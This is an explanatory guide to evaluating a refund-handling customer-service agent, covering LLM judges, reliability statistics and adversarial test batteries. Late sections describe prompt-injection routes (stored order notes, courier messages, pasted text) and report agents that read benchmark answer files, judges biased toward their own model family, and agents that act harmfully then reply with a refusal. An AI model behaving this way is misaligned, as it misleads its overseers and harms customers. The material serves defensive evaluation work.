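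So the two conditions address Anthropic's concern fairly well, but only partly address the concern about corrupt success. The kettle task needs a third condition, that the agent must not tell the customer anything false about the policy, the amount or the actions it took. Code can compare a stated amount with the database, but a person or a model must read the conversation to do most of this check, and the model will make some mistakes. Tone, length and unnecessary lookups can go into a separate quality score that doesn't affect whether the trial passes.

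## When can an automatic grader be trusted?

To check that the agent told Dana nothing false, the shop needs either a staff member or a judge, which is a language model used as a grader. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with judges where necessary, and with people mainly as a further check.

| Grader | Detects well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A wrong amount, a wrong card, a refund before the identity check | A false statement in words its author didn't anticipate |
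| Judge | False or misleading statements in any wording | Anything outside the text it receives, and some errors inside it |
| Person | The same, plus faults in the policy or the task | Little in any one case, but people are slow, expensive and don't always agree |

A code-based grader can be right about every failure it flags and still miss most failures. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, studied a business-analysis agent that works in Chinese. Every failure flagged by their rules for failed runs was real, but the rules found only a third of the failures in a more detailed item-by-item record. Another rule searched for the Chinese word for "human", and 87% of its matches were part of the word for "AI".

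Human labels aren't perfect either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had researchers choose the better answer in 400 pairs. They excluded one annotator for poor quality, and the other two agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs. The shop's staff should agree more often on whether the agent misstated the refund policy, because that question is narrower.

A judge needs its own test because its output can look fine even when its verdicts are poor. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) had two judges score whether 1,200 answers were supported by the documents supplied with them. The cheaper judge, gpt-4.1-nano, never returned a malformed result and gave plausible explanations. But given one supported and one unsupported answer, it would score the supported one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stronger judge,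 gpt-4o, reached 78% overall, ranging from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best dataset. Both models are old, so a current judge would probably do better, but the shop can't tell how much better without its own labels.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Sensitivity is the share of trials the judge passes among those that humans labelled good. Specificity is the share it fails among those that humans labelled bad.

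Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CirrusBench*, a benchmark built from real cloud-support tickets, compared their judge with experts on 141 replies.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 60 | 9 |
| Experts fail | 3 | 69 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 129 of 141 replies (91%). It passed 60 of the 69 replies that the experts passed (87% sensitivity) and failed 69 of the 72 that they failed (96% specificity). It was therefore rather strict, which the 91% agreement rate alone doesn't show.

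Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts passed 49% of the replies and the judge passed 45%, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.83.

Adjusting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every trial succeeds. If 90% of the shop's trials are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with staff 90% of the time, but its kappa and specificity are zero. Specificity is the most important measure before a release because a judge with low specificity passes bad trials.

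### Correcting the pass rate

If the shop knows both error rates, it can correct the judge's total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of trials, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. The corrected pass rate is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%. To check this, take 1,000 trials of which 862 are good. The judge passes 845 of the good trials (98%) and wrongly passes 55 of the 138 bad ones (40%), for a total of 900, or 90%.

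A grader can also underestimate an agent's success rate. The CirrusBench judge rejects so many good replies that an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time would score only about 79%.

The correction widens the margin of error. With 200 trials, an observed 90% has a margin of about four percentage points. Dividing by 0.58 increases that to seven, before accounting for uncertainty in the error rates, which the shop estimates from a limited number of labelled trials. With 70 good and 30 bad labelled trials, the formula in Lee and colleagues' paper gives a margin of about ten points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 77% to 96%. With only 30 labelled trials in the same proportions, the margin would be at least 14 points.

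The shop should then ask whether it needs the judge for its final score. If staff instead graded 100 randomly chosen trials from the final run, the margin of error would be about seven points, or about five if they graded all 200. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, and none beat human-only grading with the same number of labels. A judge did beat it on an easier benchmark. For an agent that succeeds about 90% of the time, their formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both above roughly 93% to beat human-only grading, even with unlimited trials to grade. The shop's judge is more useful during development, when the team may run thousands of trials that nobody has time to read.

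The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled trials as on the test trials. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one set of error rates for two models can make the comparison between them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The uncorrected scores put Gemma 13 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The shop should therefore label new transcripts whenever it changes the agent's model or the judge.

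### How to validate a judge

The AGO paper describes a procedure that its authors, at an Italian IT firm, require before a judge's scores can influence a release. It has these main rules:

- The team labels at least 30 cases for a rough check, and at least 100 if the judge will inform decisions.
- Both good and bad cases are present, with at least 30% in the smaller group, and some are deliberately borderline.
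- Two people label each case independently and then settle their differences. The report includes how often they agreed, as a ceiling for what to expect from the judge.
- The results apply only to that exact judge, including its model version, its written instructions and its pass mark. Any change of model or provider means validating again.

At first, a judge only flags cases for human review. It can block a release once its validation results are good enough and their confidence intervals are narrow enough. If its output is malformed, the case goes to a person, because scoring it zero would count the judge's error as the agent's failure.

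One hundred cases is still a small sample. If 30 of them are bad and the judge's true specificity is 0.60, the measured specificity could easily fall anywhere between 0.42 and 0.78. In a 300-case pilot, Zeloni and colleagues couldn't distinguish their cheap judge from guessing, and they needed the full 1,200 cases to show that it was slightly better. The shop should treat 100 as a minimum and spend any extra effort labelling bad cases.

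Bad cases may be hard to find. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time produces only about 14 failures in 100 trials, so the team would have to add failures from earlier versions or edit good transcripts to contain errors. The larger share of bad cases doesn't by itself distort specificity, which is calculated only from the bad cases. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the judge look better than it is.

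The rule about changing the judge has mixed support. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) finds that the choice of model causes more disagreement between judges than the prompt or rating scale does. But when Yu and colleagues tried four other models as their judge, accuracy changed by less than three points. Running a new judge on cases that staff have already labelled costs very little, so the shop may as well do it every time it changes the judge.

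### Yes-or-no questions instead of overall scores

Ren and Ahn tested whether judges agree more when they answer small factual questions and leave the conclusion to fixed rules. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately assessed 107 sessions with the business-analysis agent. When each model directly labelled how a session had gone, their agreement (kappa) was 0.63. When they only recorded specific events, such as a user repeating a request or giving up, and a rule turned those events into a label, kappa rose to 0.81. The method helped less for the quality of individual answers, where it was compared with a 1–5 score. The share of variation that came from the answers rather than from differences between the judges rose from 0.81 to 0.86.

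These figures measure agreement between two models from the same company, so they don't show that either model was right. Ren and Ahn say that a set of human labels is the next step. The checklist also had an advantage on answer quality, because its score included only items on which the two models already agreed reasonably well. One item that Ren and Ahn dropped asked whether the agent had overclaimed. Opus flagged overclaiming 53 times and Sonnet 15 times, with a kappa of 0.21. That item is similar to the shop's question about false statements, so splitting that question into yes-or-no items may not be enough to make it reliable.

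The same study shows how two judges can agree and both be wrong. To save money, the first round gave the judges only the beginning and end of long answers, about 6% of the text for the longest reports. When the judges read 20 of those reports in full, the average quality score fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the share judged free of internal contradictions fell from about 90% to 5%.

The shop's judge therefore needs the whole conversation, the refund policy and the results of every tool call. Without the tool results, it can't check whether a claim by the agent such as "I've refunded $40" is true. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each question and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information. The team can send the "Unknown" cases to staff.

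### Judges that favour their own family

Many judges favour answers from their own model or related models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places, and it was about as large when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, and revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. Because the doctors' review is incomplete, the study can't show whose ranking was more accurate.

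LLM judges may favour answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that judges from four open-weight families gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Text from the same family was also more predictable to the judge, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

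A judge can favour its own answers even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on yes-or-no criteria that code could verify, such as whether a program passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models, though it made few of these mistakes because 97% of its verdicts were right. Bias was much worse when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked each answer against criteria, so the shop has a good reason to use criteria. Some judges showed no bias or were harder on their own answers. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) also found that the bias was not universal, with self-preference in five of six judges.

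The shop should choose a judge from a different model family than its agent's. If it validates the judge on the agent's own transcripts, the measured specificity will already reflect any bias towards the agent's model. The bias is a greater danger when the shop compares two candidate agents built on different models, because a judge related to one of them could score it too generously.

### Does a panel of judges help?

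Using a panel of judges can reduce the effect of one judge's preference for its own model family. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. Self-preference fell but did not disappear, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

But a panel can't correct errors that its members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people. If the judges' errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong on the same pair, but they were on 51 pairs. A panel of k judges is equivalent to roughly k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and adding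 more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that extra votes barely improve accuracy, and that mixing model families doesn't by itself make errors independent. But the shop needs human labels to find its best judge, so using a panel doesn't remove the need for validation.

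Two judges from different families may still be worth the cost if the shop uses their disagreements to decide which conversations staff should read. Staff should also read a random sample of the conversations where both judges agree, because even when all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

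## How many tasks and repeated runs does a pass criterion need?

With 200 golden tasks and five runs of each, the shop can estimate its agent's success rate to within two to four percentage points. The same 1,000 runs aren't enough to show that a serious error, such as a refund without an identity check, happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. The team therefore has to choose the number of tasks and runs separately for each claim it wants to make.

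### Passing once and passing every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials of a task has a pass^3 of 42%. The same agent's pass@3 is 98%.

Pass@k makes sense when a reliable check can identify the successful attempt, as tests often can for code. Otherwise it overstates the agent's reliability. Brooker's *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* gives the example of rolling a die, where pass@10 is 83% if only a six counts as success. The shop's customers don't get ten attempts, and a second try doesn't undo a refund to the wrong card. The original τ-bench paper proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where consistency matters.

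If a task succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate of pass^k is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the kettle task succeeds in nine of ten trials. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 126 of them avoid the failed trial, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. The team calculates this estimate for each task and averages the results. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formula assumes no trial affects a later one, which is another reason to restore the database between trials.

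A simpler estimate, (c/n)^k, would give 59% for the kettle task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this estimate is too high on average. For a task that truly succeeds half the time, five trials would give an average estimate of 11% for pass^5, when the true value is 3%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a benchmark of business workflows, uses the simpler estimate anyway, because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. Those zeros are not a problem in an average over 200 tasks, so the shop should use the unbiased formula. With exactly five trials per task, that formula gives a pass^5 equal to the share of tasks that passed all five.

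Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^5. If every task succeeds 90% of the time, pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If 80% of tasks always succeed and the other 20% succeed half the time, the average is still 90%, but pass^5 is about 81%. In practice, agents often succeed at a task on some attempts but not others. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% of the tasks, but all three times on 31%.

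In 1,000 conversations spread evenly over the tasks, both of the 90% agents would fail about 100 customers, even though the second agent has a higher pass^5. But the second agent's failures all come from a fifth of the tasks, which staff could take over. The shop should therefore set a minimum average pass rate to limit how many customers the agent fails, and use pass^5 to check whether those failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

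### How precise is a score?

Suppose the agent passes 180 of the 200 tasks, with one trial each. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for pass rates because it still works when the rate is close to 100%. With p as the observed pass rate, n as the number of tasks and z = 1.96, it runs from

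(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For 180 of 200, that gives 85% to 93%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks. That is enough early in development, when one change can move the score by 20 points, but too few for a release decision. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many tasks.

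A result of 180 passes is not good evidence that the true rate is above 90%. If the shop wants the whole interval to lie above 90%, it has to require 189 passes, and an agent whose true rate is 95% would fail this criterion about 30% of the time. Before fixing the threshold, the team should work out how often a bad agent would pass and how often a good one would fail. If no threshold makes both risks acceptable, the test needs more tasks.

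### What zero failures can establish

For a serious error, the shop hopes to see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1−f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1−f)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1−f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small f, ln(1−f) is close to −f, which gives f ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At 10,000 refunds a month, that would be 100 refunds to people the agent had not identified. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

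Few teams can write 3,000 different refund tasks. When code can recognise an error, blocking it is easier than writing that many tasks. The payments system can reject any refund that lacks a completed identity check, and the tests then only have to confirm that the block works. The shop needs statistical evidence mainly for errors it can't block this way, such as false statements about the refund policy.

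The trials also have to resemble the conversations the claim is about. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. "Fewer than 1% errors" meets none of these requirements. "At 95% confidence, this version of the agent issues a refund before the identity check in fewer than 1% of refund chats of the kinds listed in the plan" could meet all three.

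### Repeated trials are not new tasks

Running each of 200 tasks five times produces 1,000 results, but the team can't use 1,000 as the sample size in the Wilson formula. If gift-card refunds confuse the agent, its five attempts at the same gift-card task will tend to fail together. Repeats improve the estimate of the agent's performance on that task but give no information about tasks outside the set.

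Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N trials each, the variance of the average pass rate is

(T + W/N) / M.

T is the variance in true success rates between tasks. W is the run-to-run variance within a task, averaged over the tasks. For a task with true success rate r, that variance is r(1−r). Running more trials per task reduces only W's contribution to the standard error, while adding tasks reduces the contributions of both T and W. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 trials per task, the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3, almost three times as large.

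How much the repeats help depends on the agent. The table shows the margin of error on 200 tasks for three agents that all average 90%.

| Agent | Margin with one trial per task | Margin with five |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, half the time on the rest | 4.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |

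The team can calculate the margin without knowing in advance which agent it has. It first calculates each task's pass share, then divides the standard deviation of the 200 shares by the square root of 200. This gives a standard error clustered by task, which the team multiplies by 1.96 to get the margin.

Tasks can also resemble each other. If the shop writes ten versions of the kettle case with different names and prices, they may all fail for the same reason, so the team should treat them as one cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. The same paper cites a finding by Messing that typical LLM evaluations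 report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which suggests that ignoring such structure is common.

If the shop can do 1,000 runs, running 1,000 distinct tasks once each would give the most precise average. But writing a task takes far more work than running it, and one trial can't show whether the agent handles a task consistently. Running 200 good tasks five times each is a sensible compromise. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier, because this changes the agent's behaviour and can increase the variance between tasks. The shop should test at the temperature it will use with customers.

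### What NIST's mixed models add

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the tasks that could have been in it. Enough repeated runs can bring the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy close to zero, but not the uncertainty about generalized accuracy. A clear difference between two systems on a benchmark therefore may not be good evidence that they differ on similar tasks outside it.

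The shop needs generalized accuracy for its release because future customers won't repeat its 200 tasks. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a regression test, which reuses the same tasks.

The publication's main proposal is to analyse results with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the model treats the log-odds of success as the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and assumes the difficulties follow a common distribution. Keller and colleagues tried this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but often had narrower intervals.

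The statistical model also estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from inconsistent answers to the same question. For example, the LLMs averaged about 83% on two groups of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. They answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. An unexpectedly high difficulty estimate can also be a sign that a task is broken.

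A mixed model requires extra assumptions. The evaluator can check some of them, but a wrong model can give a precise but wrong estimate. For a single agent on 200 tasks, the clustered standard error is probably enough. A mixed model would become more useful once the shop had run several versions of the agent on the same tasks, because it could then use all their results to estimate each task's difficulty.

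### Comparing two versions

Suppose the shop updates the agent's instructions, and the new version passes 184 tasks, up from 176 for the old one. Both versions ran on the same tasks, so the team can compare their results task by task.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 170 | 6 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the 20 tasks on which the versions disagree. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and 20 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. The four-point lead could therefore easily be luck. Pairing still reduces the margin of error on the difference to 4.3 points, compared with 5.9 if the team ignored that both versions ran the same tasks.

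McNemar's test needs one result per task and version. With five trials per task and version, the team can instead subtract the old version's pass rate from the new one's on each task, then calculate the average and standard error of the 200 differences. Software can do this; for example, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and required sample sizes, and corrects for the number of comparisons when a team tests several versions.

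A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If two versions of the agent disagree on about 10% of tasks, 200 tasks with one trial each give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of six points. Detecting a three-point difference with the same power would take about 870 tasks. Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, needs 969. Repeated trials also increase power. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising the number of trials per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

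*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) makes a similar calculation for its 500 coding problems and finds that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36. These figures seem to cover only the noise between runs on the same problems. Showing that the gain extends to new problems would take more data.

Most updates, such as a switch to a cheaper model, aren't meant to raise the score, and the shop only needs to know that the new version isn't much worse. The right method for this is a non-inferiority test. The team decides in advance how large a drop it would tolerate, say three points, and accepts the new version only if the whole 95% interval for the difference (the new version's score minus the old one's) lies above −3. A non-significant result in McNemar's test isn't enough, because a test that is too small will miss almost any difference.

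Suppose both versions pass 180 tasks and disagree on 20, ten in each direction. The difference in their scores is zero, but its interval runs from −4.4 to +4.4 points, so the new version fails the test. If the disagreements came only from run-to-run variation, five trials per task would narrow the interval to about ±2 points, and the new version would pass. Much of the uncertainty about a single agent comes from the choice of tasks. This largely cancels when two similar versions face the same tasks, which makes the case for repeated trials strong.

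*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes its bounds in advance, and it checks its test by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The shop could do the same by comparing its old version against itself. If the analysis reported a significant change, the test would probably be at fault.

The average pass rate can rise even when some tasks get worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training, with 20 trials per task. On 104 banking-support tasks, the average pass rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the pass rate fell on 28 of the tasks. Some of those drops were surely noise, but the shop should still read the transcripts of any task that used to pass reliably and no longer does.

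### The Princeton reliability study

The Princeton team's comment to NIST drew on an early version of its research. The final version, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and May 2026. The team tested them on GAIA, which has 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors.

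Each agent attempted every task five times at temperature 0. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

- They had a language model rewrite each request in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce.
- They made 20% of tool calls run into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- They changed the format of the data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently.

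After each task, they also asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

With the newer models included, reliability still lagged behind accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's narrower range of actions may make consistent behaviour easier, which is mildly encouraging for the shop.

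**Consistency.** The study scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An earlier formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, so the preprint's figures were too low. The agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87 in the corrected results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The least accurate agent succeeds on only 17% of tasks but scores 0.80, because failing a task every time also counts as consistent. The shop should therefore use this measure only alongside the pass rate.

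Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

**Robustness.** Most agents scored close to the maximum with changed formats and, as in the early version, coped well with injected faults. The result for faults is weaker than it looks because, in the study's published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a rising chance of recovery. By that code, only about 2% of calls would end in an error the agent has to handle. The researchers also say their changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice.

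Rewording was again the harder test, but mainly on GAIA, where several models lost a lot of accuracy. This may be because a slight misreading can send an agent into a different web search. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench. The shop's tasks are closer to τ-bench, but customers will phrase requests in ways its staff didn't think of. The team can find out with little effort whether that matters by writing a few rewordings of each task, as long as it keeps them in the same cluster as the original.

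**Confidence.** Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and Claude models were generally the best. Agents were much worse at telling which tasks they had failed. On the tracker, the most accurate agent, at 80%, would give a successful task a higher confidence rating than a failed one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models were better at this on τ-bench, but on GAIA they showed no improvement or got worse. Even on τ-bench, most agents' ratings were of no use for deciding which cases to hand to a person. If the shop's agent behaves the same way, the shop can't rely on it to notice its own mistakes.

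Safety was scored separately so that a good average couldn't hide a rare disaster. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were uncommon.

The researchers argue that reliability needs its own tests because equally accurate agents can differ in how predictably they fail. The only exception they accept is an agent so capable that it never fails.

The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It uses only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and a different scaffold could change the results. A language model judged the safety violations. The choice of measures and their equal weights in the overall score are partly subjective. The agents ran at temperature 0, which removes one source of variation, so agents at normal settings may be less consistent than the results suggest. The τ-bench results rest on only 26 tasks. With so few tasks,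 a score of 80% from a single run has a margin of error of about 15 points, and repeated runs remove only part of that error, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little.

The researchers also found that in some runs agents could open a file containing the GAIA answer, and that some agents found copies of the benchmark online. They blocked both routes before the final version. The shop's test environment also needs to be checked for accessible answers, because an agent that can read the expected refund from a task file would pass all five trials.

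## What must an adversarial battery cover, and what does its score mean?

An adversarial battery is a set of tests in which someone tries to make the agent break its rules or act for an attacker. It must cover each route by which an attacker can reach the agent, combined with each serious harm the agent's tools could do. Its score depends on the attacker as much as on the agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's pre-release tests, gives results for two automated attackers against another model, Claude Opus 5. On the same 40 scenarios, one attacker succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts, and the other, which had trained for longer, succeeded in 90.9%.

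### Who would attack the shop, and how?

The team starts by writing a threat model that lists who might attack, which inputs they control, what they want and which tools could do harm.

Some attackers would be customers of the shop who want refunds the policy doesn't allow. Others would be strangers who have someone else's order number and want that person's money or address. A third group might never open a chat, but could write text that the agent reads later, such as a note stored with an order or a message from a courier's tracking system.

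All four tools could do harm. The refund tool pays out money. The order lookup shows names, addresses and purchases. If the identity check accepts the wrong person, that person could get a refund or see the customer's details. The handover tool could pass a false description of the case to staff, who can approve refunds far above $100.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a large public test of this kind, with simulated versions of more than 50 common services. It separates a direct threat model, in which the user is the attacker, from an indirect one, in which an honest user makes a normal request and a third party has hidden a harmful goal in something the agent uses. The harmful goals come from more than 60 security policies and regulations, which gave over 300 categories of risk and 4,000 goals. The shop can do the same with its refund policy, because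 each rule implies at least one goal for an attacker. For example, the rule "Refunds go to the original card" implies the goal "get the agent to refund a different card".

The threat model should also state what the attacker knows. Someone who has seen the agent's instructions and the names of its tools is much more dangerous than someone who has only used the chat window.

### Building a coverage table

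Teams often sort attacks into four categories. In direct misuse, the user asks outright for something the agent must never do, such as showing another customer's address. In policy circumvention, the user wants something the agent may do in other circumstances, such as a refund for an item that never broke. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in data the agent reads. The fourth category, data leakage, differs from the others because it is a harm that any of them can cause. A team could easily write ten tests for each category and have no test of leakage through planted instructions.

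A table of channels against harms avoids this. Here is how the shop's first draft of 40 attack scenarios might look.

| Attack channel | Refund that isn't due | Another customer's data revealed | Staff misled or bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own messages | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Messages from someone posing as a customer | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Text or files that an honest customer pastes in | 2 | 0 | 0 |
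| Notes stored with the order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Courier's tracking messages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direct misuse and policy circumvention fill the top row, and the bottom three rows are indirect prompt injection. Nine of the 15 cells are empty. The shop's staff thought of the top-row attacks first because they deal with difficult customers every day.

The table reveals gaps only if it has the right rows and columns. To find the rows, the team can open a few transcripts, list every piece of text that reaches the model, and ask who can write it. To find the columns, it can ask what the worst permitted call to each tool would do. Every cell then needs either scenarios or a written reason why the attack is impossible. If the courier sends only status codes from a fixed list, nobody can plant instructions there, and the team can delete the row. If the agent doesn't need a free-text field, hiding the field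 takes less work than testing it.

A battery that omits one type of attack can hide a change for the worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. But according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model became worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in. A shop that upgraded to Opus 5.5 and tested only stored notes and tracking messages would have seen an improvement.

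Some empty cells matter more than others. The team could rate each cell from 1 to 3 for the harm one success would do, and from 1 to 3 for the number of customers one attack could reach, then multiply the two. Revealing data through tracking messages might score 3 × 3 = 9, since one planted text could affect every chat about a parcel from that courier. Obtaining an undeserved refund through a customer's own messages might score 1 × 1 = 1, because it costs the shop at most $100 at a time. The team then fills the high-scoring cells first and gives them more attempts. The ratings are rough judgements, so the team should settle them before it sees any results.

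The shop should report a separate result for each harm, though, because in a single severity-weighted score many harmless results could hide a serious one. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks on an agent succeeded 57% of the time on average across five harmful tasks. The mildest task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger. The worst was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. That attack succeeded much less often than the average, but it would do far more damage.

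### Three kinds of attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Published figures are calculated in at least three ways. Suppose the shop makes 25 attempts at each of its 40 scenarios, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all in the same four scenarios.

| Measure | Definition | Shop's result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | 30 of 1,000, or 3% |
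| Per scenario | Share of scenarios with at least one success | 4 of 40, or 10% |
| After k attempts | Chance that at least one of k attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged over scenarios | 3% for k = 1, rising to 10% for k = 25 |

If the 30 successes had come from 30 different scenarios, the rate per attempt would still be 3%, but the rate per scenario would be 75%.

The attack success rate after k attempts is pass@k, with a successful attack counted as a pass. This metric describes attackers better than customers, because an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once. If c of n attempts at a scenario succeed, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k). With two successes in 25 attempts, an attacker who gets ten attempts has an estimated 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula treats the attempts as interchangeable, which is reasonable when the team repeats one fixed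 attack. If the attacker learns from each failure, the team should instead record how many scenarios the attacker had beaten by attempt k.

Each scenario also needs an exact definition of a successful attack, and the grader should check for it in the database where possible. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two popular toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal. A grader that read only the reply would have counted those attacks as failures.

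### Why attempts are not independent

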